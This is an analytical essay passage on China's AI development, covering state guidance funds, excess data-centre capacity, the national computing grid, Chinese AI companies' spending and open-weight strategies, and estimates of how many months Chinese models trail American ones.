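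The property slump made matters worse. Local governments had paid for their funds largely from land sales and through financing vehicles, which are companies that borrow on their behalf. Both sources shrank after 2020, and many governments could not deliver the capital they had promised. DiPippo and colleagues cite a study of 1,849 guidance funds in which only 26% had reached their target size by 2021 and only about a third had made any investment. In 2022 investigators also accused senior managers of the chip fund of corruptly steering billions to favoured firms.

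In January 2026, four central bodies issued trial rules for the funds. The rules list what funds may and may not back, forbid them to create hidden local debt, and require an annual review that can lead to warning letters or cuts in management fees. A year earlier, the State Council had told evaluators not to judge a fund on a single failed project. These measures address real faults, but officials who run a six-year fund and leave after four years will probably still prefer quick results.

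Wang defends the system despite all this, because overbuilding can create strong industries even as it ruins investors. About 500 electric-vehicle ventures appeared in China between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 of them later closed, but the survivors learned to build cars cheaply enough to sell around the world. She sees the same thing starting in AI, where a price war cut the cost of using Chinese models by more than 90%. This argument works well for products but less well for data centres, because customers benefit from cheap cars and models, while nobody benefits from an unused data centre full of ageing chips.

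### Data centres without customers

In 2022 the government launched "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a scheme to move computing from the crowded east to western provinces with cheap land and power. Local officials responded by announcing more than 500 data-centre projects nationwide, of which at least 150 were complete by the end of 2024, according to TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. Many of the projects were outside the west.

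Malay Mail (2025) reported that, according to four sources, around 20 to 30% of the centres' capacity was in use. A project manager said investors and local governments had not looked closely at demand because they expected the state and its companies to become their customers. TechRadar, relaying MIT Technology Review, gave a similar estimate, reporting that up to 80% of the new capacity was idle. Both figures rest on unnamed sources or local press, so the true rate could be quite different. But operators in Zhengzhou were reportedly giving away vouchers for free computing time, and some developers elsewhere were selling their chips, which suggests that demand was weak.

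The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* blames competition between local governments for speculative building and fragmented facilities. It cites these problems in rejecting Elon Musk's suggestion that abundant power alone could win the AI race for China. Choosing remote western provinces was another mistake, according to Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, who told Malay Mail that building there "lacks economic justification in the first place" because lower operating costs come with worse performance and access.

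In 2025 the central government responded through the NDRC. It reviewed projects across the country, stopped local governments from taking part in small ones, and began to ask for signed customers and a minimum rate of use, according to w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power*. Developers have since scrapped more than 100 projects. The NDRC was correcting the results of Beijing's own instruction, which local officials had followed too eagerly.

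### The national computing network

In the longer term, the government plans to connect the data centres and sell their capacity as one service. Officials at the July 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai compared computing to electricity from a light switch, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). In April 2026, the central leadership had already listed the network as one of six national infrastructure systems, alongside water, power and logistics.

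Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) put China's computing capacity for AI at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. One exaflop is a quintillion calculations a second. More than 70 data corridors link the main hubs, and a national platform is connecting the systems of 31 provincial-level regions. Over 10,000 businesses have registered on the platform's marketplace. These are official figures, and they don't show how much of the computing capacity is in use.

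Xinhua's best example is Inner Mongolia, where green power costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) per kilowatt-hour and the cold air can cool servers for nearly ten months a year. Data from there reaches Beijing within 5 milliseconds. Twenty of the country's 30 leading private computing companies have moved there and invested more than 200 billion yuan. Chai's criticism of remote sites seems too broad for a region this close to Beijing, though it could still apply to places further west.

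China is building some data centres for reasons that have little to do with AI rivalry. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, compared China's last two energy plans and found that the new one, from June 2026, treats computing as a source of electricity demand. The largest clusters of data centres are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, among the regions that waste the most wind and solar power because the grid can't absorb it. China's solar exports are also causing resentment abroad. Ma concludes that the government wants data centres to use up the surplus at home.

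China's building programme is still much smaller than America's. Two trillion yuan over five years is about $60 billion a year, and Trivium China compares this with $760 billion of capital spending by the big American cloud companies in 2026. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the leading American firms outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. He suggests that Chinese companies can spend less because they also use state-backed data centres. Even if the whole $60 billion were added to the Chinese companies' spending, the American firms would still be spending about five times as much.

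### Has the state concentrated its compute?

China's government has not visibly gathered the best chips and researchers in one or a few projects, as we would expect if it were racing to build AGI. The Wire China found no signs of major investment in an AGI project like the Manhattan Project, which built the United States' atomic bomb. *Full Stack*, a RAND study by Chan, Smith and colleagues (2025), found that private firms were driving most of the growth in Chinese AI and that the state was allocating AI chips to companies inefficiently. In *China's AI industrial policy* (2025) and High Capacity's *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), Kyle Chan, the study's lead author, argued that Chinese policymakers are not focused on a race to AGI.

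Talent is just as dispersed. Cities use cash to compete for researchers, and Shenzhen offers its top recruits one-off payments of 1.6 to 3 million yuan. Local governments have created their own state-backed laboratories, such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which do basic research and train people. Ben Murphy noted in DigiChina's forum that the Five-Year Plan promises leading companies more freedom to choose their technical approach and partners on state-funded projects, which suggests that the government is not gathering everyone into a single effort.

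The best evidence on the other side dates from 2026. Under the draft data-centre plan, state-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the facilities and join them into a single grid by 2028. At least 80% of the technology would be Chinese, though local chip production could hold the plan back, according to Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. China Mobile is already building gigawatt-scale data-centre parks, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). A park that large could support a very large training run. The same article reports the industry ministry's announcement that it can now monitor computing power nationwide.

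These measures give the state more control over where computing happens. But the network is meant to sell capacity to thousands of businesses rather than reserve it for one laboratory. The draft plan would be evidence of a state race to AGI if officials set aside a large share of the new capacity for a particular model or institute, but nobody has reported that they have.

Hannas and colleagues expect China to seek AGI by routes other than ever larger language models, and would say that a giant cluster is the wrong thing to look for. If those routes need less computing, an important project could be small enough to escape notice. The lack of a giant cluster is good evidence against a crash programme based on large models, but weak evidence against a modest programme based on another approach.

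China could also change course and centralise AI development. Centralised state programmes built an atomic bomb by 1964 and launched a satellite in 1970, when the country was far poorer than it is now. Today the state owns the telecoms companies and holds "golden shares", stakes of 1 or 2% that carry board seats or vetoes, in ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. It could probably take control of the largest computing clusters quickly by ordering companies to hand them over. The many small data centres would be much less useful, since training a leading model works best with huge numbers of similar chips on very fast connections in one place. Officials can monitor scattered machines of different makes, but they can't easily combine them into one supercomputer.

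It is harder to say what might prompt such an order. Singer and Sheehan (2025) show in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has alternated between promoting growth and tightening control since 2017, depending on how leaders judged the country's technology and economy. A new fear of falling behind could therefore shift policy again. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests that this fear could come partly from what American companies say. The more they describe their models as dangerous and demand controls on China, the more reason Chinese leaders have to see them as part of an American security project.

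### Managed pluralism or a state-directed drive

The state steers AI development even without a central project. In *China's Approach to AI*, the media scholar Haiqing Yu (2026) starts from an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The stage consists of power stations, data centres, domestic chips, trained people and digital platforms, which the state plans together. Companies then compete on it. Yu calls the result "managed pluralism", in which many companies take part but the state controls the stage and sets the rules.

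In chips, for example, Huawei and its smaller Chinese rivals get tax breaks, and the state requires or quietly encourages public bodies and state-linked data centres to buy from them. This guarantees the chipmakers a minimum level of sales while they improve, without the government having to pick a single winner. Yu also notes that provinces and cities compete with one another for talent and investment, so there is competition among local governments as well as companies.

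*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* describes the government as an investor, regulator and customer that works with private firms in "dynamic, non-coercive ways". Calling the relationship non-coercive is too generous. The state can veto decisions at ByteDance and fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan in 2021, so it doesn't need to give orders very often.

The Jamestown Foundation describes a much more unified effort, in which China has tied research on AGI and everyday applications into "a single, state-directed project". It says the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets the standards for evaluating models. Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, which has a preface from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, finds that state intervention is spreading across almost every major industry. DiPippo and colleagues likewise describe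 a system that has become more centralised and more concerned with security under Xi.

Yu would accept most of these facts but disputes that they describe a single project, and the history of the funds and data centres supports her. A single directed project would not have produced 150 makers of humanoid robots, or more than 500 data-centre schemes, over 100 of which developers later scrapped. The central government can easily start a rush like this but has trouble controlling it. It has campaigned against the duplication, so far without much effect, in Wang's judgement.

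The state's influence also varies by firm. Zhipu adapted its language models to Huawei and Cambricon chips before the Five-Year Plan was final. Sun says it did so because running on domestic hardware had become a practical condition for winning large public contracts. A company that earns most of its money from private customers has less reason to follow such signals and more reason to watch its competitors.

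## What Chinese AI companies do and why

Most of China's leading AI models come from seven companies. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are internet giants that pay for AI mainly with profits from shopping, advertising and games. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are younger, make little besides AI and depend heavily on investors. All seven need the government's goodwill, but customers, competitors and chip supply explain more of what they do.

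### Customers, investors and chips

In the third quarter of 2025, Alibaba spent 35 billion yuan on a price war over food delivery. A year later, it put 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) into AI infrastructure in a single quarter. *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI* (王, 2026) describes this as going from "all in" on delivery to "all in" on AI. Government policy alone does not seem to explain the change, because sales of Alibaba's AI products had at least doubled year on year for 13 quarters in a row, starting in 2023, and the State Council did not launch AI Plus until August 2025. Revenue at Alibaba's cloud division, which rents out computing power and models, rose 53% to 61 billion yuan.

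Tencent is developing AI partly to protect its existing business. In November 2026 the company called AI a matter of survival and warned that firms that failed to embrace it would be overthrown. Its messaging app WeChat has 1.4 billion users, who also shop, pay and play games there, and an outside AI assistant that did these things for them could take much of that business. Tencent has therefore built its own assistant into WeChat. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that about 30 million people use the assistant every day and that managers would be pleased if it added 10 or 20% to WeChat's revenue. Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, already brings in more than $500 million a year at its current rate. But *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (智东西, 2026) calculates that the new AI products together reduced Tencent's quarterly operating profit by about 15 billion yuan.

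The younger companies have no such profits to draw on, and they sell to different customers. MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, largely from consumer apps, according to its listing prospectus. Zhipu earned most of its money in China, by installing models on clients' own computers, so it has more reason to please Chinese officials. Both companies are listed in Hong Kong. By June 2026 investors valued Zhipu at $95 billion, MiniMax at $17.7 billion and Moonshot, which is still private, at $30 billion (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). These values depend on the companies' position among model makers, so a bad release can lower them sharply.

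Competition at home also keeps prices low, without the government having to order it. In May 2024 DeepSeek offered a capable model at a very low price, and within weeks ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu had cut their prices too. Low prices attract users, but every answer uses computing power, and heavy users can cost a company more than they pay. Alibaba's division for AI research and apps took in 4.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026 and lost 10.5 billion, partly because of the cost of running its Qwen app. Foreign customers are attractive partly because Chinese customers pay so little.

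A shortage of advanced chips limits all seven companies. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in November 2026 that Chinese companies had less access to advanced computing power, whether they rented it abroad or built data centres there. He expected Tencent's next model to take longer as a result, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027*. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, lowered the cloud business's growth target for the following year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. He attributed the cut to new export controls on computing power and said Alibaba might also scale back its long-term plans for data centres, 饶 (2026) reported in *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*.

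Chinese companies have usually trained models on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference, which means running the trained model to answer users' requests. Inference is easier to move to domestic chips because a company can spread it over many separate machines. Wu now says Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. He did not say how much of the training will run on those chips, but if they can handle most of it, American export controls will constrain Alibaba less.

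Buying Chinese chips also pleases the government. Feng (2026), in *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*, reported that ByteDance was giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget to reduce geopolitical risk and to heed Beijing's call. Both motives lead to the same purchases, so it is hard to tell how much of the shift is obedience. The government has also restricted companies' choices. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers, so a company that wants the best foreign hardware now has to satisfy both governments.

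### How the spending compares

Tencent's capital spending has grown fastest. It reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times the figure a year earlier, and 166 billion over the first nine months, according to 李's *腾讯再投814亿元加码AI，投入产出拐点何时出现？* (2026). ByteDance is private and publishes less. In September unnamed sources said it was considering spending $70 billion in 2026, more than twice its 2025 total. They also said it had arranged a $29.6 billion loan after seeking $20 billion. 鞭牛士's *字节跳动获近300亿美元贷款，为今年亚洲第二大美元贷款* (2026) compares the $70 billion with up to $725 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together.

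| | Latest capital spending | Effect on the company's finances |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 50.5 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 60% | 34.5 billion yuan more cash went out than came in |
| Tencent | 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 527% | 69.1 billion yuan more cash went out than came in, because of advance payments for computing |
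| ByteDance | $70 billion under consideration for 2026 | First-half profit fell slightly, to $20 billion |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up to $725 billion in 2026 | |

The three Chinese companies would together spend roughly $140 billion a year if ByteDance spends the full $70 billion, Tencent's fourth quarter matches its third, and Alibaba spends all year at the rate of its last two reported quarters. The four American companies would then be spending about five times as much. That ratio is smaller than the eight to one that Goldman Sachs estimated, partly because Chinese spending has jumped and partly because these assumptions are generous. ByteDance alone would be spending nearly 40% as much as the average of the four American companies.

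The gap in computing power is probably wider than the gap in spending. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most efficient chips, and some of their increased spending goes toward higher prices. Alibaba listed higher prices for chip components among its reasons for spending more, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026). Lau expects equipment to stay expensive through 2027.

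Spending on AI is hurting Chinese tech companies financially. Alibaba's profit for the June quarter fell 75% as its spending on AI infrastructure rose (Reuters, *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending*, 2026). ByteDance's first-half profit slipped even though revenue grew by around 30% (The Information, *ByteDance's First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*). In August Alibaba sold HK$80 billion (about $10 billion) of new shares to pay for AI. Managers at Alibaba and Tencent tell investors to expect the financial strain to ease in 2028. If it doesn't, the spending may be hard to sustain.

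DeepSeek has begun to raise money on a scale that few startups have matched. It raised about 50 billion yuan in June 2026, in its first round with outside investors, and another 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) in October, at a valuation of 615.5 billion yuan. Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, noted that the company had increased its fundraising target twice and that analysts expected it to list soon. The money is for training, computing power and staff, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), and DeepSeek is also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia. OpenAI had agreed a larger round, of $40 billion, in March 2025.

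If AGI will come from scaling, meaning training ever larger models on more data with more chips, these figures put American companies well ahead. They can train larger models, try more experiments at once and recover faster from a failed run. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to accept this. According to 第一财经's *张一鸣再发声谈字节AI* (2026), he told his AI staff that the company could compete with OpenAI and Anthropic but would match them in 2029 or 2030 "at the earliest". He was most worried about data, since ByteDance trains its models on less of it. Foreign media reported that the company was already training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, comparable to Anthropic's largest.

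The spending gap doesn't determine how far apart the models are. Much of the American money pays for data centres that serve customers, which doesn't directly make the next model more capable. A company that is behind can also skip experiments that others have already shown to fail. And if AGI depends on a method that nobody has found yet, the company with the most chips is more likely to find it, but not certain to.

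### Why companies give models away

Releasing models openly brings Chinese companies foreign users and free development work, which is valuable when they are short of money and have few staff abroad. A programmer in another country can download a model and try it without signing a contract or speaking to a salesperson. If the model works, the programmer adapts it to a particular language or job and often publishes the result. Other people write software that makes the model faster or easier to use.

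Kyle Chan reports in a Brookings article that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. New models adapted from Chinese ones also outnumbered those adapted from American ones in early 2026. Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, called "fast and cheap".

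Foreign businesses may also not trust a Chinese company with their data. They can run an open model on their own computers without sending anything to China, and they can keep using it if their country's relations with China get worse. This removes only some of the risk, since a downloaded model could still have hidden flaws or repeat official Chinese views on politics. An open model is still much easier to sell to these businesses than a closed Chinese service.

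In Chan's account, Chinese developers earn money from free models by building up a large group of users and selling them support and help with installation. Alibaba can also rent those users the computers to run its models. Its cloud division made an operating profit of 8.8 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, which almost covered the loss from AI research and apps. A startup with no cloud of its own has a harder time earning money, because anyone else can host its model and take the revenue.

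State encouragement also helps explain why Chinese companies release their models openly, though it is unlikely to be the main reason. AI Plus promotes open-source software, and a company that becomes popular abroad can present itself to officials as a national success. But DeepSeek was releasing models openly well before AI Plus, and the companies that gain the most commercially from openness have been the most open.

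Some Chinese companies release their best models, while others keep them closed. In 2025 DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax made their leading language models available to download. Alibaba released many versions of Qwen but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, for paying customers, and ByteDance released smaller models while selling its best ones as a service. The difference makes commercial sense, because a startup needs attention and has little to lose, whereas Alibaba and ByteDance can sell a closed model directly to the hundreds of millions of users they already have. Chan still counted most leading Chinese models as open in March 2026.

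The startups may yet follow the giants in charging for exclusive access to their best models. DeepSeek's new investors will eventually want a return, and this would be an obvious way to provide one. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, is in a good position to resist because he kept control of the company, but a public listing would probably increase the pressure.

Open releases are evidence against the idea that China's government sees these models as a decisive weapon, because a government that saw them that way would be unlikely to let American companies download them. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company that trails the leaders gives away little that they don't already have. It would be much stronger evidence if a Chinese company took a clear lead and still published its best model.

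### Efficiency, adoption and machines

Chan thinks Chinese and American AI companies are running different races. American companies spend heavily on computing power in the hope of reaching AGI, he argues, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products. He attributes the difference to Chinese developers' shortage of chips and money and to their government's preference for practical uses.

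**Efficiency** means getting more from each chip. A mixture-of-experts model consists of many smaller networks and uses only a few of them for each word, so it needs less computation than an ordinary model of the same size. An ordinary language model also compares every word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the comparisons. DeepSeek's V3.2 model reduces this work with sparse attention, which picks out a limited number of earlier words and ignores the rest. Quantization stores each parameter less precisely, so a model fits on fewer chips. A trillion parameters take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each, 1 terabyte at 8 bits and half a terabyte at 4.

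Some of the apparent efficiency may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic has reported large-scale distillation of its models by three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. Chan thinks this explains only part of their success, because distillation has limits and the companies publish real innovations that American AI leaders acknowledge. ByteDance now says it won't use distillation. Zhang told colleagues not to borrow other models' outputs for a temporary place in the rankings. His position is convenient while American companies are complaining, but it also suggests that he wants a model that can do more than imitate others.

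Chan's case for **adoption** rests mainly on open models and the growing overseas business of Chinese cloud companies. He gives many examples of **physical integration**. Nio, XPeng and BYD put voice assistants and driver-assistance software in their cars, and WeRide, Baidu and Pony.ai are taking robotaxis to cities abroad. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE released a phone whose assistant can operate other apps by itself, but it soon had trouble accessing WeChat and other major apps. WeChat's owner, Tencent, has its own assistant to promote, so the dispute illustrates how hard Chinese companies compete with one another.

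The events of 2026 support Chan on adoption and machines but weaken his contrast on scale. Since he wrote in March, ByteDance has considered doubling its spending, Tencent's has grown several times over, and DeepSeek has raised more than $20 billion. Chinese companies did this as soon as they could find the money, so their efficiency looks more like a way of coping with scarcity than a preference for small budgets and clever engineering. An industry analyst quoted by Global Times also expected them to keep scaling, with most leading Chinese models having between 5 and 8 trillion parameters in 2027.

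Zhu Wenjia, who leads work on ByteDance's models after their initial training, said much the same at an awards ceremony in Beijing in December 2026. He said that the leading foreign laboratories might be using close to 200 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to train a model and that Chinese companies were using several times fewer. ByteDance could respond only by making its computing as efficient as possible, according to 钛媒体's *字节公开AGI自研路线*. Its training system uses more than 55% of the chips' theoretical capacity, at least 1.3 times what common open-source systems achieve.

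Efficiency helps Chinese AI companies, but it can't close a fivefold gap in spending by itself. American companies can also copy any method their Chinese competitors publish and combine it with more chips. Efficiency therefore gives Chinese companies a lasting advantage only when it leads to something else, such as cheap models that run on phones and in cars.

### Founders who want AGI, and a scientist who doubts the method

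Liang Wenfeng is the clearest exception to Chan's description. At an online meeting in May 2026, he repeatedly told investors that he was pursuing AGI. He said DeepSeek was interested only in work that would make its models more intelligent. Founders often make such claims when they are raising money, but Liang's is much more believable because he put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the June round, nearly half the total. That investment also kept him in control of the company.

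Eddie Wu went further at Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025, describing AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Alibaba's spending is large, but that is to be expected from a cloud company with impatient customers, and Wu has been willing to reconsider it when chips ran short. Alibaba would probably need most of the same data centres even if he had never mentioned superintelligence.

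ByteDance also seems to want more than a better chatbot in the near term. ByteDance's Zhu Wenjia said AGI was still in its opening stage and that companies that took shortcuts would struggle to reach the upper limits of intelligence (王, 2026, *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！*). The company has dropped performance reviews and quarterly-style targets for Seed Edge, its long-term research group, and refuses to invest in other companies that make general models so that it can concentrate on its own.

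Some Chinese scientists want AGI but doubt that larger language models will produce it. The best known is Zhu Songchun, who left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 and founded the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He compares systems that learn from vast amounts of data to parrots, which can repeat speech without understanding it. He would rather build something like a crow, which can work out how to use passing cars to crack nuts. He says AI should move from "big data, small tasks" to "small data, big tasks". His institute has built a virtual child named Tong Tong, which has goals of its own and learns by acting in a simulated home.

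Zhu Songchun has doubts about scaling, but in 2023 he proposed that China give general AI the priority it once gave to the atomic bomb and its first satellite. If he is right about the method, America's lead in chips matters much less than it seems. But language models have kept improving with scale, and his approach has not yet produced anything comparable in general use. ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek are focusing mostly on larger models.

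### Whether the race is between companies

Many people who reject the idea of a race between the two states say the real race to AGI is between companies, chiefly American ones. The behaviour of Chinese companies fits the idea of a race between companies well. They cut prices when a competitor does and measure their models against those of OpenAI and Anthropic. In August 2026 ByteDance made AI one of its three core businesses and told all its staff that foreign rivals had opened a gap in large models, according to 财新's *字节跳动开全员会复盘AI业务进展 称大模型被海外竞对拉开差距* (2026). The companies would have reason to do these things even if neither government had an AI strategy.

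Some Chinese companies are also trying to build AGI, although most of the money is American and, by ByteDance's own account, American companies are ahead. At least three of the seven Chinese companies have leaders who name AGI or superintelligence as a goal, including the two with the largest models or budgets. They differ from the American companies mainly in their expectations. Zhang hopes to catch up in 2029 or 2030, which would be pointless if he thought the first company to reach AGI would win everything before then. He appears to expect a long contest in which a company can arrive late and still survive.

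Chinese AI companies sometimes have a stake in their rivals' success. Tencent invested in DeepSeek while developing competing models, and the two could benefit from each other even if DeepSeek took the lead. American technology companies have made similar investments in AI startups.

State-owned investors provided 27% of the money in DeepSeek's October round and technology companies nearly 42%, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek千亿融资曝光*. That gives the government a stake in the company, but not obviously control over its research. Some people had expected the national chip fund to lead the June round, but Liang led it himself.

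Governments have more influence through chips. Washington restricts which chips Chinese companies may buy or rent, and Beijing restricts which ones they may import. Both governments therefore affect how quickly companies such as Tencent can train new models, whether or not either is trying to reach AGI. Lau expects all Chinese AI companies to rely on domestic chips eventually. If so, their progress will depend less on decisions in Washington and more on how well China's chipmakers do.

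## How far apart the two countries are

The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026, the best Chinese AI model anyone could download was about three months behind the best model American companies were selling. Other estimates from the same year range from two to eight months, mostly because the evaluators tested different skills.

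The Chinese model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had alarmed Americans in July by beating Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models at front-end coding, which means building the visible parts of websites and apps. Until then, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 with about 3 trillion parameters. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that K3.1 Pro ranked above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one widely used index at launch.

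### Counting the months

Raschka calculates a lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as a given open-weight model. His scores come from an index that combines many tests into one estimate of general ability. Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较* describes the index.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September 2026. Moonshot released Kimi's weights 64 days later, on 4 November. No open model did better in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. If we count only to 23 October, when Moonshot announced the model, the lag is 52 days. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, then drops suddenly, so a single measurement depends partly on its date. We also can't tell from the lag when a Chinese model will reach 368, which Claude Fable 5.2 scored in December.

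The lag between open and closed models also differs somewhat from the lag between China and the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, which put it about three months behind Kimi. ByteDance and Alibaba have kept some of their best models closed, and this method excludes those models. *Open-weight models*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also compares open models with closed ones. When Epoch AI compared the two countries directly, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. Those data seem to end in late 2025, before either Kimi K3 model.

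### Why the estimates differ

On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model, released in April 2026, was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests and found that V4 performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

CAISI estimates an ability θᵢ for each model *i* and a difficulty δⱼ for each task *j* from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The probability that a model solves a task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies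 the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 solves half the time.

The gap was small on familiar tests that both models had nearly mastered. On a set of difficult science questions, V4 got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. The gap was wider on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, where V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%, and on a cybersecurity test, where they got 32% and 71%. DeepSeek had a commercial reason to choose flattering tests. CAISI isn't neutral either, because its job includes advancing American leadership in AI, but it fixed its tests in advance and used some that the developers couldn't have trained on. Its figure is the better guide to how V4 handles unfamiliar work, though DeepSeek's may be closer to the truth for a customer who wants help with mathematics.

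Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. On 35 tests that Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 but the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Old tests also hide gaps once every model scores close to 100%. The research firm SemiAnalysis therefore uses different tests for each era and sets the best result to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, nearly matching the 95.5 of GPT-4o, which was then about seven months old. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an Artificial Analysis index, matches V3 with the older Claude 3 Opus and puts the lag at 9.8 months.

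Cybersecurity matters most to governments, and the evaluators disagree about it too. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October 2026, reported a longer lag than Epoch AI had found for general ability. The best open model Barry tested was Zhipu's GLM-5.3, and Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro a week later. In July 2026, CAISI had found the opposite for an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, whose cyber skills were closer to the frontier than its overall ability. The results for Kimi K3 are even less certain, because CAISI estimated its cyber ability from a single set of 41 tasks.

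In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI has since tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three simulated computer networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held", since Mythos 5 dates from June. A model that is months behind can still do damage. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

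Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, that length has doubled every 5.5 months. They were about 4.4 months ahead, so they could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). Mozilla found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months.

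Such forecasts have a poor record. In *Prediction*, Dborin extended the trend on another index and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that day.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, data from 2023 to about the end of 2025 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average |
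| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall; cyber only | about 6; about 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |
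| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | about 3 |

### Unreleased models and copied answers

All these estimates leave out unreleased models. If Anthropic had a private model that scored 337 three months before it released Fable 5.1, Kimi's true lag in December was about six months instead of three. This is why Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, think the public figures probably understate the gap. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the error depends on which side holds its models back for longer.

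Copying doesn't change the measured lag, but it affects what is likely to happen next. A company that relies on distillation needs another company's better model to copy, so it would struggle to take the lead. Its progress would also slow if American companies managed to block distillation.

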